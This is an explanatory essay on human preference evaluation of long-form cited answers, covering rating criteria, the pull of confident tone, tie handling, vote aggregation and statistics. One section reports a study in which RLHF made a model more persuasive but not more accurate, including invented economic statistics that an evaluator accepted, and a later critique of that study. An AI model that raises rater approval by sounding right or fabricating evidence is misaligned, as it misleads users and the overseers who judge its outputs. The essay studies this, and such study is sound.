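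They also argue that the long instructions are more objective, because with short ones it is harder to know what criteria raters used. The comments that Xu and colleagues analysed weaken this argument, since the raters' stated reasons didn't follow the order of priority very closely. Detailed criteria can even make judgements less accurate. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to evaluate them. In some judgements the lawyers chose between two documents, and in others they scored one document against a detailed checklist. The choices reached 0.669 and the checklist scores 0.542 on a measure of how often the document intended to be better came out ahead. The choices also took less than half as long.

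That result is only indirect evidence about WebGPT, whose seven steps also ended in a choice. *AIR* (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction with an AI judge. Adding detailed guidelines to the judge's prompt lowered the average benchmark score of models trained on its judgements by 0.9. Neither result shows that WebGPT's steps did harm, but using a long list of criteria isn't evidence that the final verdict is better.

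The argument about blinding is stronger, because WebGPT's style is close to the demonstrators' but still differs from Reddit users' once the citations are removed. Later evidence suggests that hiding the source of an answer only partly works. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI answers, edited to remove laboured explanations, with real ones from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu. People more often judged the real answers to be human-written, but they preferred the AI answers 67.4% of the time. Since raters can notice a difference in style and still prefer the AI answer, it is hard to say whether imperfect blinding helped or hurt WebGPT.

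Removing citations also makes a claim from a good source look the same as one the model made up, unless the rater searches for it. And raters judged answers in a form no WebGPT user would have seen. The researchers wanted a test that was both blind and close to real use, but these aims conflict when a system is designed to cite its sources.

Their last reason is that people on ELI5 ask for original, simplified explanations, which weren't among OpenAI's criteria, and that many questions get only a few low-effort replies. In one randomly chosen example, a user asked why society treats certain words as "bad". WebGPT wrote about 125 words on taboo subjects, slurs and strong emotions. The top Reddit answer was two sentences recommending a podcast, so beating it shows very little about the model.

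Xu and colleagues had experts compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a later version of GPT-3 that had no browser. The experts chose the model's answers 61.8% of the time. The questions and raters were different from WebGPT's, so the seven-point gap between this and WebGPT's 69% doesn't measure the benefit of browsing. But the result suggests that much of WebGPT's success against Reddit came from the weakness of the Reddit answers. The demonstrators' answers were a better test, because the demonstrators had the same tools as WebGPT and were trying to do the same job.

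However, the researchers wrote the short version because real users may not share their detailed criteria, and there is some evidence that they don't. Zhang and colleagues analysed 1.17 million answers from the three sites and found that the number of votes was more closely linked to emotional appeal and memorable expression than to explicit reasoning, which had a weak negative link. But Reddit users may vote for an answer because it's a good joke, so votes are a poor guide to what the person who asked found helpful. The contractors who used the short version weren't typical users either, since few people fact-check every doubtful claim in an answer.

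The short version is also valuable because of how OpenAI trained the model. A reward model trained on votes from the seven-step procedure selected each of the model's answers from 64 drafts, whereas the demonstrators wrote only one. When raters used the same procedure to compare the model's answers with the demonstrators', the model had an advantage because it had been fitted to the raters' habits, including any bad ones. The new contractors had supplied none of the training votes, and they still preferred the model's answers to Reddit's. This is some evidence that the model's gains weren't limited to pleasing raters who followed the long instructions, although a win over stronger answers than Reddit's would have been more convincing.

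## What do the criteria mean, and what happens when they conflict?

The raters who compared GopherCite's answers with Reddit answers had five criteria to apply: plausibility, helpfulness, fluency, conviction and appropriate detail. These are all everyday terms, and raters can easily confuse each one with a related quality. For instance, an answer can be plausible without being true, or convincing without any evidence to support it.

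### Plausible or true

An answer counts as implausible if it is off-topic or incoherent, or if the rater can't tell whether it makes sense as a reply. Plausibility doesn't depend on truth, so the answer that bread goes hard only because it dries out is plausible, though mostly wrong.

Conversely, GopherCite's strawberry answer is supported but not plausible, because it repeats the question as if it were a reason. The claim that strawberries have their seeds on the outside is also not quite true, since botanists regard each "seed" as a tiny fruit with the real seed inside.

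When someone asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked this answer as both plausible and supported. Menick and colleagues partly blame the answer format, which requires a quote. Few web pages state that an energy drink doesn't make people grow wings, so the system will struggle to find a passage that supports the true answer.

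The GopherCite paper measured the problem on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite people to repeat popular misconceptions. When raters saw GopherCite's answers with quotations, they marked 59.3% as plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters saw the same answers without quotations, next to a list of trusted right and wrong answers, and marked only 22.2% as truthful and informative. So at least 37% of the answers passed the first test and failed the second. The gap would be smaller on ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to cause trouble. The raters' comments suggest that they knew the claims weren't literally true, but marked them as plausible and supported because the quotations did, in a sense, back them up.

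### Helpful or complete

DeepMind left "helpful" undefined. It most naturally means that an answer gives the person who asked what they need, while a complete answer covers every part of the question and every important cause. For example, it would help someone with a stale loaf to know that warming it softens it for a while, but a complete explanation of why bread goes stale could leave that out.

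A complete answer can also be unhelpful, because extra reasons help only if they are right. In one comparison from Xu and colleagues, an expert judged two answers to why people go bald on top but keep the hair at the sides. GPT-3's answer gave two causes, a hormone and exposure to the sun. The Reddit writer admitted that the matter seemed unsettled, then described one theory about tension in the scalp. The expert preferred GPT-3's answer because it covered both hormones and the environment, while the other relied on a single theory that might not be accurate. Yet sunlight is a doubtful explanation for this pattern of hair loss, and the expert pointed out that neither answer mentioned genes, the usual cause.

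### Fluent or clear

Fluent text is grammatical and flows well. Text is clear if its reader can follow it, so clarity also depends on the reader. "Bread stales through the retrogradation of amylopectin" is fluent, but most people who ask why bread goes stale wouldn't understand it. A Reddit post with no capital letters and two typos can explain the same thing clearly.

DeepMind asked GopherCite's raters to look for "fluent and coherent" answers but didn't mention clarity, which seems to be what raters want most. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor for both WebGPT's raters and the experts hired by Xu and colleagues. A GopherCite rater who cared about clarity would have had to count it under helpfulness or natural writing.

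Fluency no longer separates systems very well. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers checked texts written by four language models and by people, and found spelling or grammar mistakes in only about 1% of the texts.

### Detailed or long

Detail is specific information, and a short answer can have plenty of it. For example, "23.4°" is a detailed answer to a question about the tilt of the Earth's axis. An answer can also be long because it repeats itself, and it can include true details that don't explain anything.

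The amount of detail differs from the other criteria because the ideal is somewhere in the middle. A rater can usually see which of two answers has more detail, but must still decide whether that is good or bad, and a baker and a child would want different amounts of detail about bread. In *Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025), raters scored the amount of information as −1 for too little, 0 for enough and 1 for too much. A developer who only asks which answer is more detailed won't learn whether the rater thought the extra detail made the answer better or worse.

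### What the plausibility gate decides

In the Reddit comparison, an answer wins automatically if it is the only plausible one, so answers must be plausible before the other criteria count. How often this rule decides the comparison depends on how often answers are implausible. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being plausible, exactly one will be plausible in 18% of comparisons. At 70%, that rises to 42%. Menick and colleagues report that about 90% of GopherCite's answers were plausible on questions people typed into Google. The rate was lower on ELI5 questions. For the version trained with reinforcement learning, it fell further when the reward model had more drafts to choose from.

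With the gate, one borderline judgment can decide a comparison. When someone asked whether sites on Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, get free domains, GopherCite replied "No, Tor websites use pseudo-domain names ending in .onion." Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, perhaps because it doesn't mention cost, but another rater could reasonably have called it plausible. Under the Reddit rules, that one judgment could make the answer lose to a plausible but false one.

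There is still a good argument for the gate, since a true statement about something else doesn't help the person who asked. But the only compulsory rule in the Reddit comparison concerns relevance and sense, so raters have to weigh accuracy against the other criteria.

### One pair, several verdicts

Suppose the question is why hot water freezes faster than cold. Both answers are invented, and each includes a link the rater can't open.

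Answer A reads: "It isn't certain that it does. Some experiments have found hot water freezing first, but others couldn't repeat the result. If the effect is real, evaporation or dissolved gases may play a part, and researchers don't agree on which."

Answer B reads: "Hot water freezes faster because some of it evaporates, which leaves less to freeze. Erasto Mpemba, a Tanzanian schoolboy, noticed this in 1963, when his hot ice-cream mix froze before a classmate's cooler one. Scientists have since proved that evaporation is the cause."

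Answer A is accurate. The story about Mpemba in answer B is real, but its last sentence is false. Both answers are plausible, so the gate decides nothing. Suppose the rater has read something about the dispute and would give these marks out of five:

| Criterion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 5 | 3 |
| Fluent and coherent | 4 | 5 |
| Convincing | 2 | 4 |
| Right amount of detail | 4 | 4 |

Raters don't really do sums like this, but the marks make it easy to see what different weights would do.

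| How the rater weighs the criteria | A | B | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 15 | 16 | B |
| Helpfulness counts double | 20 | 19 | A |
| Conviction counts double | 17 | 20 | B |
| Conviction doesn't count | 13 | 12 | A |
| Fluency doesn't count | 11 | 11 | Tie |

Answer A wins only if the weight on helpfulness exceeds the weight on conviction plus half the weight on fluency. DeepMind's list does not rank the criteria, so every row of the table is consistent with it. If 40% of raters weigh the criteria in a way that favours A and the rest favour B, A will get 40% of the votes. A different mix of raters would give A a different share against the same answer B.

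If raters instead follow a ranked list strictly, the first criterion on which the answers differ decides the comparison. The four criteria can be ranked in 24 orders, and A wins in the eight that put helpfulness ahead of both fluency and conviction. DeepMind listed its criteria in one of those eight orders, so a rater who mistook the list for a ranking would choose A. WebGPT's order, which starts with unsupported information, would also favour A, provided that B's sources didn't support B's last sentence.

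Ranking the criteria makes verdicts more predictable, but under a strict ranking, a very small difference on the first criterion outweighs a huge one on the second. This is probably why OpenAI made its order only a rough one. Letting raters weigh the criteria freely avoids this problem, but their votes then reflect their own priorities as much as the quality of the answers.

Neither method helps if the marks are wrong. A rater who has never heard of the dispute may find B more helpful, because it answers the question as asked while A seems to dodge it. B would then be at least as good as A on every criterion in the table, so it would win under any weights or order that gave the differences some importance.

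### The case for conviction

Convincing the reader is a worthwhile goal for an answer, because a reader who learns why the answer is correct doesn't have to take it on trust. They can check the reasoning, use it elsewhere and notice if it doesn't fit the case at hand.

Checking for conviction can also catch faults that the other checks miss. GopherCite's answer to a question about what makes Swiss watches so sought after was that they range from entry-level to luxury models. The passage it quoted confirms this range, and raters marked the answer as plausible and supported. But the passage doesn't link the price range to the demand, and most countries' watches could be cheap or expensive without being sought after. Raters who asked themselves whether the answer convinced them would have a reason to say no.

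No other criterion in the Reddit comparison mentioned correctness, so without the conviction criterion, a rater following the list could have chosen between a true answer and a false one only on style and usefulness.

### The case against it

A claim is supported if the evidence is good enough to establish it. Conviction is the rater's state of mind, and it can come from the evidence, a confident tone, an impressive-looking source or a prior belief in the claim.

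Good evidence can also fail to convince people. In a group of 23 people, the chance that at least two share a birthday is slightly over 50%. A few lines of arithmetic prove this, yet many people don't believe it. A rater who finds the proof unconvincing and marks it down has followed the instructions.

It is also unclear what a hedged answer should convince the rater of. Answer A about freezing water could completely persuade a rater that the effect is disputed, but the rater might still give it a low mark for conviction because it doesn't commit to a cause. DeepMind's wording allows both readings, and the second penalises an answer for being honest about what isn't known.

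Hosking and colleagues tested how tone affects people's judgement of facts. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Some of the time, a hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and unsure, or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked whether each text contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of texts in which each group found a factual error:

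| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive texts, where the crowd workers found the fewest. The cautious texts were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which explains part of the difference in real errors. But it doesn't explain why the crowd workers found more errors in the cautious texts.

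The crowd workers were supposed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They were paid 60 pence for each pair of texts, and half of them earned more than £13 an hour, so that half spent less than three minutes on each pair. That isn't long to read two texts, look up their claims and search for several other kinds of error. The result therefore applies best to raters who are in a hurry or can't look things up. GopherCite's raters weren't allowed to look things up.

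The figures in the researchers' column are less certain than they look. The 300 texts were spread over five styles, including two that varied how complex the language was, so each figure is based on about 60 texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing for, and acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. None of the texts was an answer with citations, and quotations or links might have made the crowd workers more or less careful.

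Another group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each text was, which is close to what DeepMind meant by convincing. These ratings correlated at 0.68 with separate ratings of overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect match. Hosking and colleagues point out that the influence could run in either direction, because good texts may simply seem more assertive. If so, a developer who asks raters to reward conviction will often reward quality too. This becomes a problem when conviction and quality diverge, as they did for factual errors.

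### What happens when a model trains on conviction

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on people's judgements makes a model more persuasive without making it more accurate. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the rewards. For each question about a story of around 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), their model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it.

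The researchers trained the model with two reward models in turn. They built one from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. Then 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after training. They had three minutes and access to the story, and earned twice as much for a correct judgement as for a wrong one.

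Training barely changed how often the model was right, but people accepted its answers more often. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people accepted as correct rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second. In a similar test with computer programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The freelancers who judged the answers used their full three minutes with both versions of the model, so they hadn't become lazier. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence looked more relevant. In one case it made up economic statistics, and the evaluator mentioned them as a reason to agree.

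The experiment had serious flaws that weaken it as evidence against rewarding conviction. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, not the story. Training therefore couldn't teach the model to be right, and the model could raise its score only by sounding right.

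They then re-ran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the study with people or re-run the other two versions. They don't dispute the general risk, only that this experiment shows how large it is in ordinary training. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often face the same limits, but the paper doesn't mention this.

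So the figures from the freelancers still measure how persuasive that particular model became, but they don't show that normal training, with the necessary information available, would have the same effect.

This flaw is relevant to answers with citations because a reward model that scores arguments about a story it never receives is in much the same position as a rater who can't open an answer's links. If developers train on votes from such raters, they are training mostly on how faithful an answer sounds, with little information about whether it is faithful to its source. DeepMind avoided most of this problem by training GopherCite mainly on votes from raters who could see the quotation, and used the conviction criterion only to test the finished system.

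A developer could keep the benefit of conviction and reduce the risk by asking raters whether an answer gives good reasons to believe it, rather than whether it convinces them. The instructions could add that a confident tone isn't a reason. This wording would probably have some effect. Hosking and colleagues found that when workers had first checked a text for a list of errors, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of people who hadn't seen the list. But raters can only judge the reasons they see, and an invented statistic can look like a good reason.

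### Which qualities decide real choices

Asking raters to explain their choices is the simplest way to find out what they care about. In the written reasons that Xu and colleagues analysed, the experts mentioned factuality more often than any other quality. Completeness was decisive in 12 of 50 justifications from the experts and six of 50 from WebGPT's raters. Xu and colleagues suggest that WebGPT's raters concentrated on qualities like conciseness because non-experts can judge those more easily.

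One weakness of written reasons is that people don't always know why they chose something. Nobody is likely to write "I picked B because it sounded sure of itself". Two later studies instead estimated statistically how much each quality mattered, by checking which qualities best predicted the verdict. They reached nearly opposite conclusions about accuracy.

Kamoda and colleagues collected four answers to each of 300 ELI5 questions, two from Reddit and two from ChatGPT. Three crowd workers scored every answer from 0 to 3 for acceptability, their overall verdict, and from 0 to 3 for factuality. They also scored the amount of information and the formality of the language, both with an ideal value in the middle. The researchers then fitted a formula that starts from a perfect acceptability score of 3 and subtracts a penalty for each shortcoming:

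acceptability ≈ 3 − 2.05 × *f* − 0.74 × *a* − 0.34 × *s*

Here *f* is how inaccurate the answer is, from 0 for fully accurate to 1 for not accurate at all. The other two letters stand for the amount of information and the style, and each is 0 if that aspect is ideal and 1 if it is off in either direction. The formula predicted scores quite well for answers it hadn't been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.85.

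Factuality has by far the largest weight, nearly three times that of the amount of information, but in practice the difference is often smaller. An answer that scores 2 out of 3 for factuality loses about 0.68 points, slightly less than a fully accurate answer loses for being too short. Factuality dominates mainly because badly wrong answers lose so many points.

A quality with a small weight can also settle a choice between similar answers. When the same workers picked the best of the four answers, they chose ChatGPT's formal version 47% of the time and its casual version 36%. The two versions had almost the same average acceptability, 2.46 and 2.36, and the researchers' requests for them differed mainly in the style they asked for.

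Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, used a much larger dataset of 1.3 million pairs of long-form answers. They measured nine qualities in a sample of about 5,000 pairs and calculated how well the difference in each one predicted the preferred answer:

| Quality | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
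| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

Coherence predicted the winner far more strongly than fluency, although DeepMind had combined the two in a single criterion. Factuality had hardly any influence. Relevance had a negative weight, which looks strange because people presumably don't prefer irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that wordy answers may have scored well on relevance but put people off. Another possibility is that relevance, coherence and completeness tend to rise and fall together, in which case a formula of this kind can give one of them too much weight and offset that with a negative weight on another.

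The researchers took the data they describe as human preferences from three existing collections and didn't ask anyone to make new comparisons. One collection contains votes from Chatbot Arena, and another contains comparisons gathered by Xu and colleagues. The third, which supplied about 70% of the sample, comes from Reddit and the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. There, a comment counts as preferred over another if it was posted later but ended up with a higher score. The timing rule is sensible because earlier comments have longer to collect votes. But the people who voted for one comment may never have read the other, and none of them had any instructions.

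Software also produced all nine quality scores. A language model judged coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency, and a small one helped check the facts. If the fact-checking was unreliable, the true influence of accuracy would be larger than 0.05. The whole formula predicted the preferred answer only 68% of the time, so the table leaves out much of what decided these votes.

The disagreement about factuality is easier to understand if we know who judged the facts in each study. An earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues, which used 900 texts without hidden instructions about tone, also belongs in this comparison.

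| Study | Who judged the facts | Who gave the overall verdict | Influence of factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamoda and colleagues | Crowd workers with ten search results | The same workers | Largest of three qualities |
| Hosking and colleagues | Crowd workers | Other crowd workers | Small, far below refusing to answer |
| Jahan and colleagues | Software | Mostly Reddit and Stack Exchange users | Sixth of nine qualities |

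Factuality mattered most when the same person judged both the facts and the answer as a whole. That could be because Kamoda and colleagues' workers had search results to hand and took the facts seriously, or because a low opinion of an answer affects every score a person gives it. Hosking and colleagues saw this second effect when they showed workers texts written for a different request. The workers correctly marked the texts as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in them, even though a text's relevance doesn't affect whether its statements are true.

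These studies are compatible if people strongly prefer answers they *believe* to be accurate but aren't very good at telling which ones are. Differences in tasks and methods could also explain some of the gap, and factual errors were fairly rare in the texts that Hosking and colleagues used. If the first explanation is right, replacing the criterion "convincing answers are better" with "accurate answers are better" would change few votes unless raters also had a way to check accuracy.

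## How are the choices turned into a result?

Suppose raters compare systems A and B on 100 questions, and A wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 55%. Dropping the ties makes it 45 out of 80, or 56.25%. Both figures are correct, but the second leaves out the comparisons in which the rater had no preference.

Dropping ties moves a win rate away from 50%, unless it is exactly 50%. If *t* is the share of ties, the distance from 50% grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *t*), which here turns 5 points into 6.25. The win rate of Krishna and colleagues' system against human answers would fall from 23% to 17%.

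The number of ties also depends on the setting. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website where users vote on anonymous answers from two AI systems that search the web. In a test against a model that couldn't search, the searching models won 126 comparisons, lost 90 and tied 99. Their win rate was 55.7% if each tie counts as half a win and 58.3% if ties are dropped. On a general chat site, where the same model competed with and without search, 45% of votes were ties, compared with 31% on the search site. Dropping ties would therefore multiply the win rate's distance from 50% by a different factor on each site.

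A win rate that counts each tie as half a win can hide how often raters had no preference. Ten wins, no losses and 90 ties give 55%, the same as 55 wins and 45 losses, even though no rater in the first case preferred the other system. The safest practice is to publish the number of wins, losses and ties.

### What raters are allowed to answer

| Options | What the developer loses |
|---|---|
| A or B only | Raters who see no difference must guess, and their guesses look like preferences |
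| A, B or tie | Two good answers and two bad ones look the same |
| A, B, both good or both bad | Little, unless the developer later merges the two kinds of tie |
| A, B or unsure | A close contest looks the same as a question the rater didn't understand |
| Five points, from "A much better" to "B much better" | Raters differ in what they call "much better", and most analyses ignore the distinction |

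The usual reason for forcing a choice is that raters may use ties to avoid hard comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave annotators three strengths of preference in each direction and no "equal" option, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Some evidence suggests that this recovered real preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, the annotators still leaned consistently towards one in 45.5% of cases.

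Three to five people judged most pairs, and 22% of cases still ended in a tie, with preferences averaging out to about zero. The researchers left these pairs out of the training data. They couldn't have identified the ties with only one vote per pair.

Developers often collect more detail than they use. The evaluators in *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) could choose "both good" or "both bad", but the analysis counted both as ties. GopherCite's comparison with Reddit counted "Unsure" as half a win, so some half-wins may have come from raters who were confused.

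Five-point scales make little difference to rankings. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, found that using all five points to calculate win rates did not change the order of the models, but that the scale helped annotators feel confident in their choices. Nakano and colleagues merged "much better" with "better" even for training, which may have wasted information. When Wang and colleagues gave stronger preferences more weight in training, their reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better answer, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. A different way of using preference strength left the score at 91.5.

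Training also needs a rule for ties. Nakano and colleagues trained their reward model to predict a 50% chance of each answer in a tied pair being preferred, so the model still learned from ties which answers were about equally good.

### Combining several votes on one question

Six new raters judged each pair in GopherCite's comparison with Reddit, and the majority vote decided the result. The researchers used six because they expected to discard some votes. Before starting, each rater judged four easy examples, and the researchers threw out the work of anyone who got more than one wrong. About 85% of raters passed.

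A majority vote reduces the effect of a careless rater, but it also changes what the win rate measures. Suppose three people judge each of 100 questions. B wins 60 questions by two votes to one, and A wins the other 40 by three to none. A has 60% of the votes but wins only 40% of the questions. More often, majority voting exaggerates a lead. If every rater independently has a 60% chance of preferring A on every question, A will win 65% of majority votes among three raters and 68% among five. Win rates from studies with different numbers of raters therefore aren't directly comparable.

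An even number of raters can also split equally. When this happened, Menick and colleagues' software returned the label with the lower number, which for the "plausible and supported" judgement meant "false". This rule is cautious for a quality check, but it could bias preference results, because the model's answer would win every split vote if it always had the lower number. Counting a split as half a win avoids this.

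Averaging annotators' ratings can give a different result from taking a majority vote. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which two annotators slightly prefer the first answer and one slightly prefers the second. The majority favours the first answer, but the average rounds to zero, so their method discards the pair.

### Why to count questions instead of votes

Six votes on one question aren't independent evidence about a system, because all six raters judge the same answer. If GopherCite quotes an irrelevant passage, most of them will vote against its answer. Their agreement makes it clearer that this answer was bad, but provides little evidence about how the system would do on other questions.

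Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about asking a model one question several times. He recommends averaging the results for each question first, then calculating the uncertainty from those averages. Survey researchers have a formula for how much repetition costs, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models:

effective votes = total votes / (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

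Here *m* is the number of votes per question and ρ is the correlation between two votes on the same question, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 121 questions and six votes each, there are 726 votes. If ρ is 0.4, they count as only 242 independent votes. Adding more raters to the same questions couldn't raise that above about 300, but 726 votes on 726 different questions would count as 726 independent votes.

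Votes from the same person are also related. Five contractors supplied about half of the data for WebGPT, including the demonstrations, so their habits could have had a large influence. Adding questions doesn't solve that problem if the same few people judge them.

### The margin of error

For a win rate *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual margin of error is

*z*·√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *z* sets the level of confidence. GopherCite's win rate against Reddit was 0.429 on 121 questions, and Menick and colleagues used *z* = 1.645, which gives a 90% interval:

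1.645 × √(0.429 × 0.571 / 121) = 1.645 × 0.045 = 0.074

This is the ±7.4 points in their paper. If they repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 90% of the intervals would contain the true win rate. Many other papers report 95% intervals, which use a *z* of 1.96 and would give a margin of ±8.8 points here. Neither margin covers errors that would remain with new questions, such as bias from instructions that favour one style.

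The formula assumes that every result is a win or a loss. Counting ties as half-wins makes the scores vary less, so the formula gives a margin that is too wide, as Miller points out for fractional scores in general. The correct version replaces *p*(1 − *p*) with *p*(1 − *p*) − *t*/4, where *t* is the share of comparisons that are ties. If a fifth of GopherCite's comparisons had been ties, the margin would have been ±6.6 points, and the top of the range would have fallen from 50.3% to 49.5%. Whether the result counts as a defeat for GopherCite may depend on the number of ties.

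*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of interval when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The problem is greatest for win rates near 0% or 100%. For example, a system that won all 20 of its comparisons would wrongly get a margin of error of zero. The formula works well near 50%. For GopherCite, it gives an interval of 35.5% to 50.3%, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 35.7% to 50.4%.

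To compare two systems that faced the same opponent on the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference on each question. In the same test, the best version of GopherCite won 42.9% against Reddit, and the weakest baseline, a Gopher model without fine-tuning, won 30.4%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't show that the systems were equally good. Both answered the same 121 questions, and some Reddit answers were probably hard for either system to beat. Taking the difference on each question removes much of that shared variation. If the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 12.5-point gap would fall from 6.1 points to 4.3.

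### How many comparisons are enough

To plan a test, a developer has to decide what difference is worth finding. A common standard is a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference. If the true win rate is *d* away from one half, the number of independent, untied comparisons needed is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4*d*²)

For a win rate of 55%, *d* is 0.05 and *n* is about 780. At WebGPT's ten minutes per comparison, that takes 130 hours. If a fifth of comparisons end in ties, the developer needs about 980 questions to get 780 untied comparisons. Halving *d* quadruples *n*, so detecting a 52.5% win rate takes over 3,000 comparisons.

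Used in reverse, the formula shows that a test with 121 questions and no ties has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true win rate is below about 37% or above about 63%. GopherCite could therefore have been noticeably worse than the Reddit answers, or slightly better, without the test reliably detecting it.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a stricter standard of 90% power, which requires about 2.63/*d*² judgements, or 1,050 for a 55% win rate. Lee applied this standard to pairs of models on Chatbot Arena that already had at least 200 untied votes. Half of these pairs differed so much that about 26 votes would have been enough, but the closest tenth needed about 400 or more. Lee suspects that pairs with a clear winner attract more votes, so a typical comparison may need more votes than these pairs did.

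Lee advises starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 untied judgements to estimate the difference. In his example, a model wins 56% of 50 judgements, so the full test needs about 730. But the 95% margin on that pilot is ±14 points, so the true figure could easily be 52% or 65%. A pilot can show that one system is far ahead, but it gives a poor estimate of a small lead. It's safer to base the size of the full test on the smallest difference that would affect a decision.

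A test that finds no clear winner doesn't show that the systems are equal. To show that they are close enough to be interchangeable, the developer needs an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that matters.

### Scoring more than two systems

Win rates are harder to compare when systems have faced different opponents. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving each system one score, *s*, and assuming that

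P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B))

Suppose A scores 1.0, B 0.4 and C 0. A's lead over B is 0.6, so A should win 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or 65%, of their comparisons. B should beat C 60% of the time, and A should beat C 73% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. Software finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

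Many leaderboards convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. On *Search Arena*, the top model had 1,151 points and the bottom one 973, which implies that the top model would win about 74% of comparisons between the two.

The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain. A's odds against B are 1.82 to 1 and B's against C are 1.49 to 1, so A's against C must be 2.72 to 1. Linking WebGPT's win rates against Reddit users and against demonstrators relied on the same assumption. The assumption fails if raters apply different criteria in different comparisons. A single score per system also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. That could happen if A is clearer than B, B is better sourced than C, and C has more useful detail than A.

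The basic formula does not account for ties. As *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains, the usual fix is to count a tie as half a win for each side. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models give ties their own probability, which is higher when two scores are close. This could be useful for cited answers, which often tie. In simulations and tests, *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties.

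Rankings can also be unstable at the top, where scores are often close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing very few votes can change which models lead. Published scores therefore need intervals, as win rates do.

### Adjusting for length and citations

If one system writes longer answers than another, a developer may want to know how they would compare at equal length. The common method adds a term to the formula:

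P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*A − *s*B + β*x*))

Here *x* is the difference in length between the two answers, usually rescaled so that one unit is a typical difference. The coefficient β and the scores are estimated together from all the votes. If β is 0.3 and two systems have equal scores, an answer that is one unit longer should win 57% of the time. Further terms can account for the number of citations or the kinds of sites cited. Miroyan and colleagues found positive coefficients for length and number of citations.

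A positive coefficient for length means that longer answers won more often than the systems' scores alone would predict. It doesn't mean that adding words to an answer would win votes, because longer answers may also explain more, and the formula can't separate the two effects unless it includes a measure of explanation. Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis "purely correlational".

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and its answers are typically one unit longer. With β at 0.3, the adjusted win rate is about 53%, whether A's extra words are padding or useful content. The adjustment is fair if they are padding, but if A writes more about stale bread because it explains the starch as well as the water, the adjustment takes away credit for the better explanation.

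Adjusting for the number of citations can also overstate how much users like links. Miroyan and colleagues tested two versions of a model from Perplexity, an AI search company. The version that could take in more search results cited more sources and won 63.9% of its comparisons, while the other won 57.6%. Users may have liked the additional links, or the model may have written better answers because it had read more. The adjustment would attribute both effects to the links.

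When the researchers adjusted for length, number of citations and types of source at once, the models' scores moved closer together. They warn that accuracy and coverage may be linked to the number of citations, so the adjustment could have removed some real differences in quality. It's therefore better to publish both the original and adjusted scores.

An experiment can test whether adding a link affects raters' choices. A developer could add an irrelevant link to copies of some answers, show raters either the original or the copy at random, and compare the win rates. Only the link would differ, so a gap larger than expected by chance would show the link's effect.

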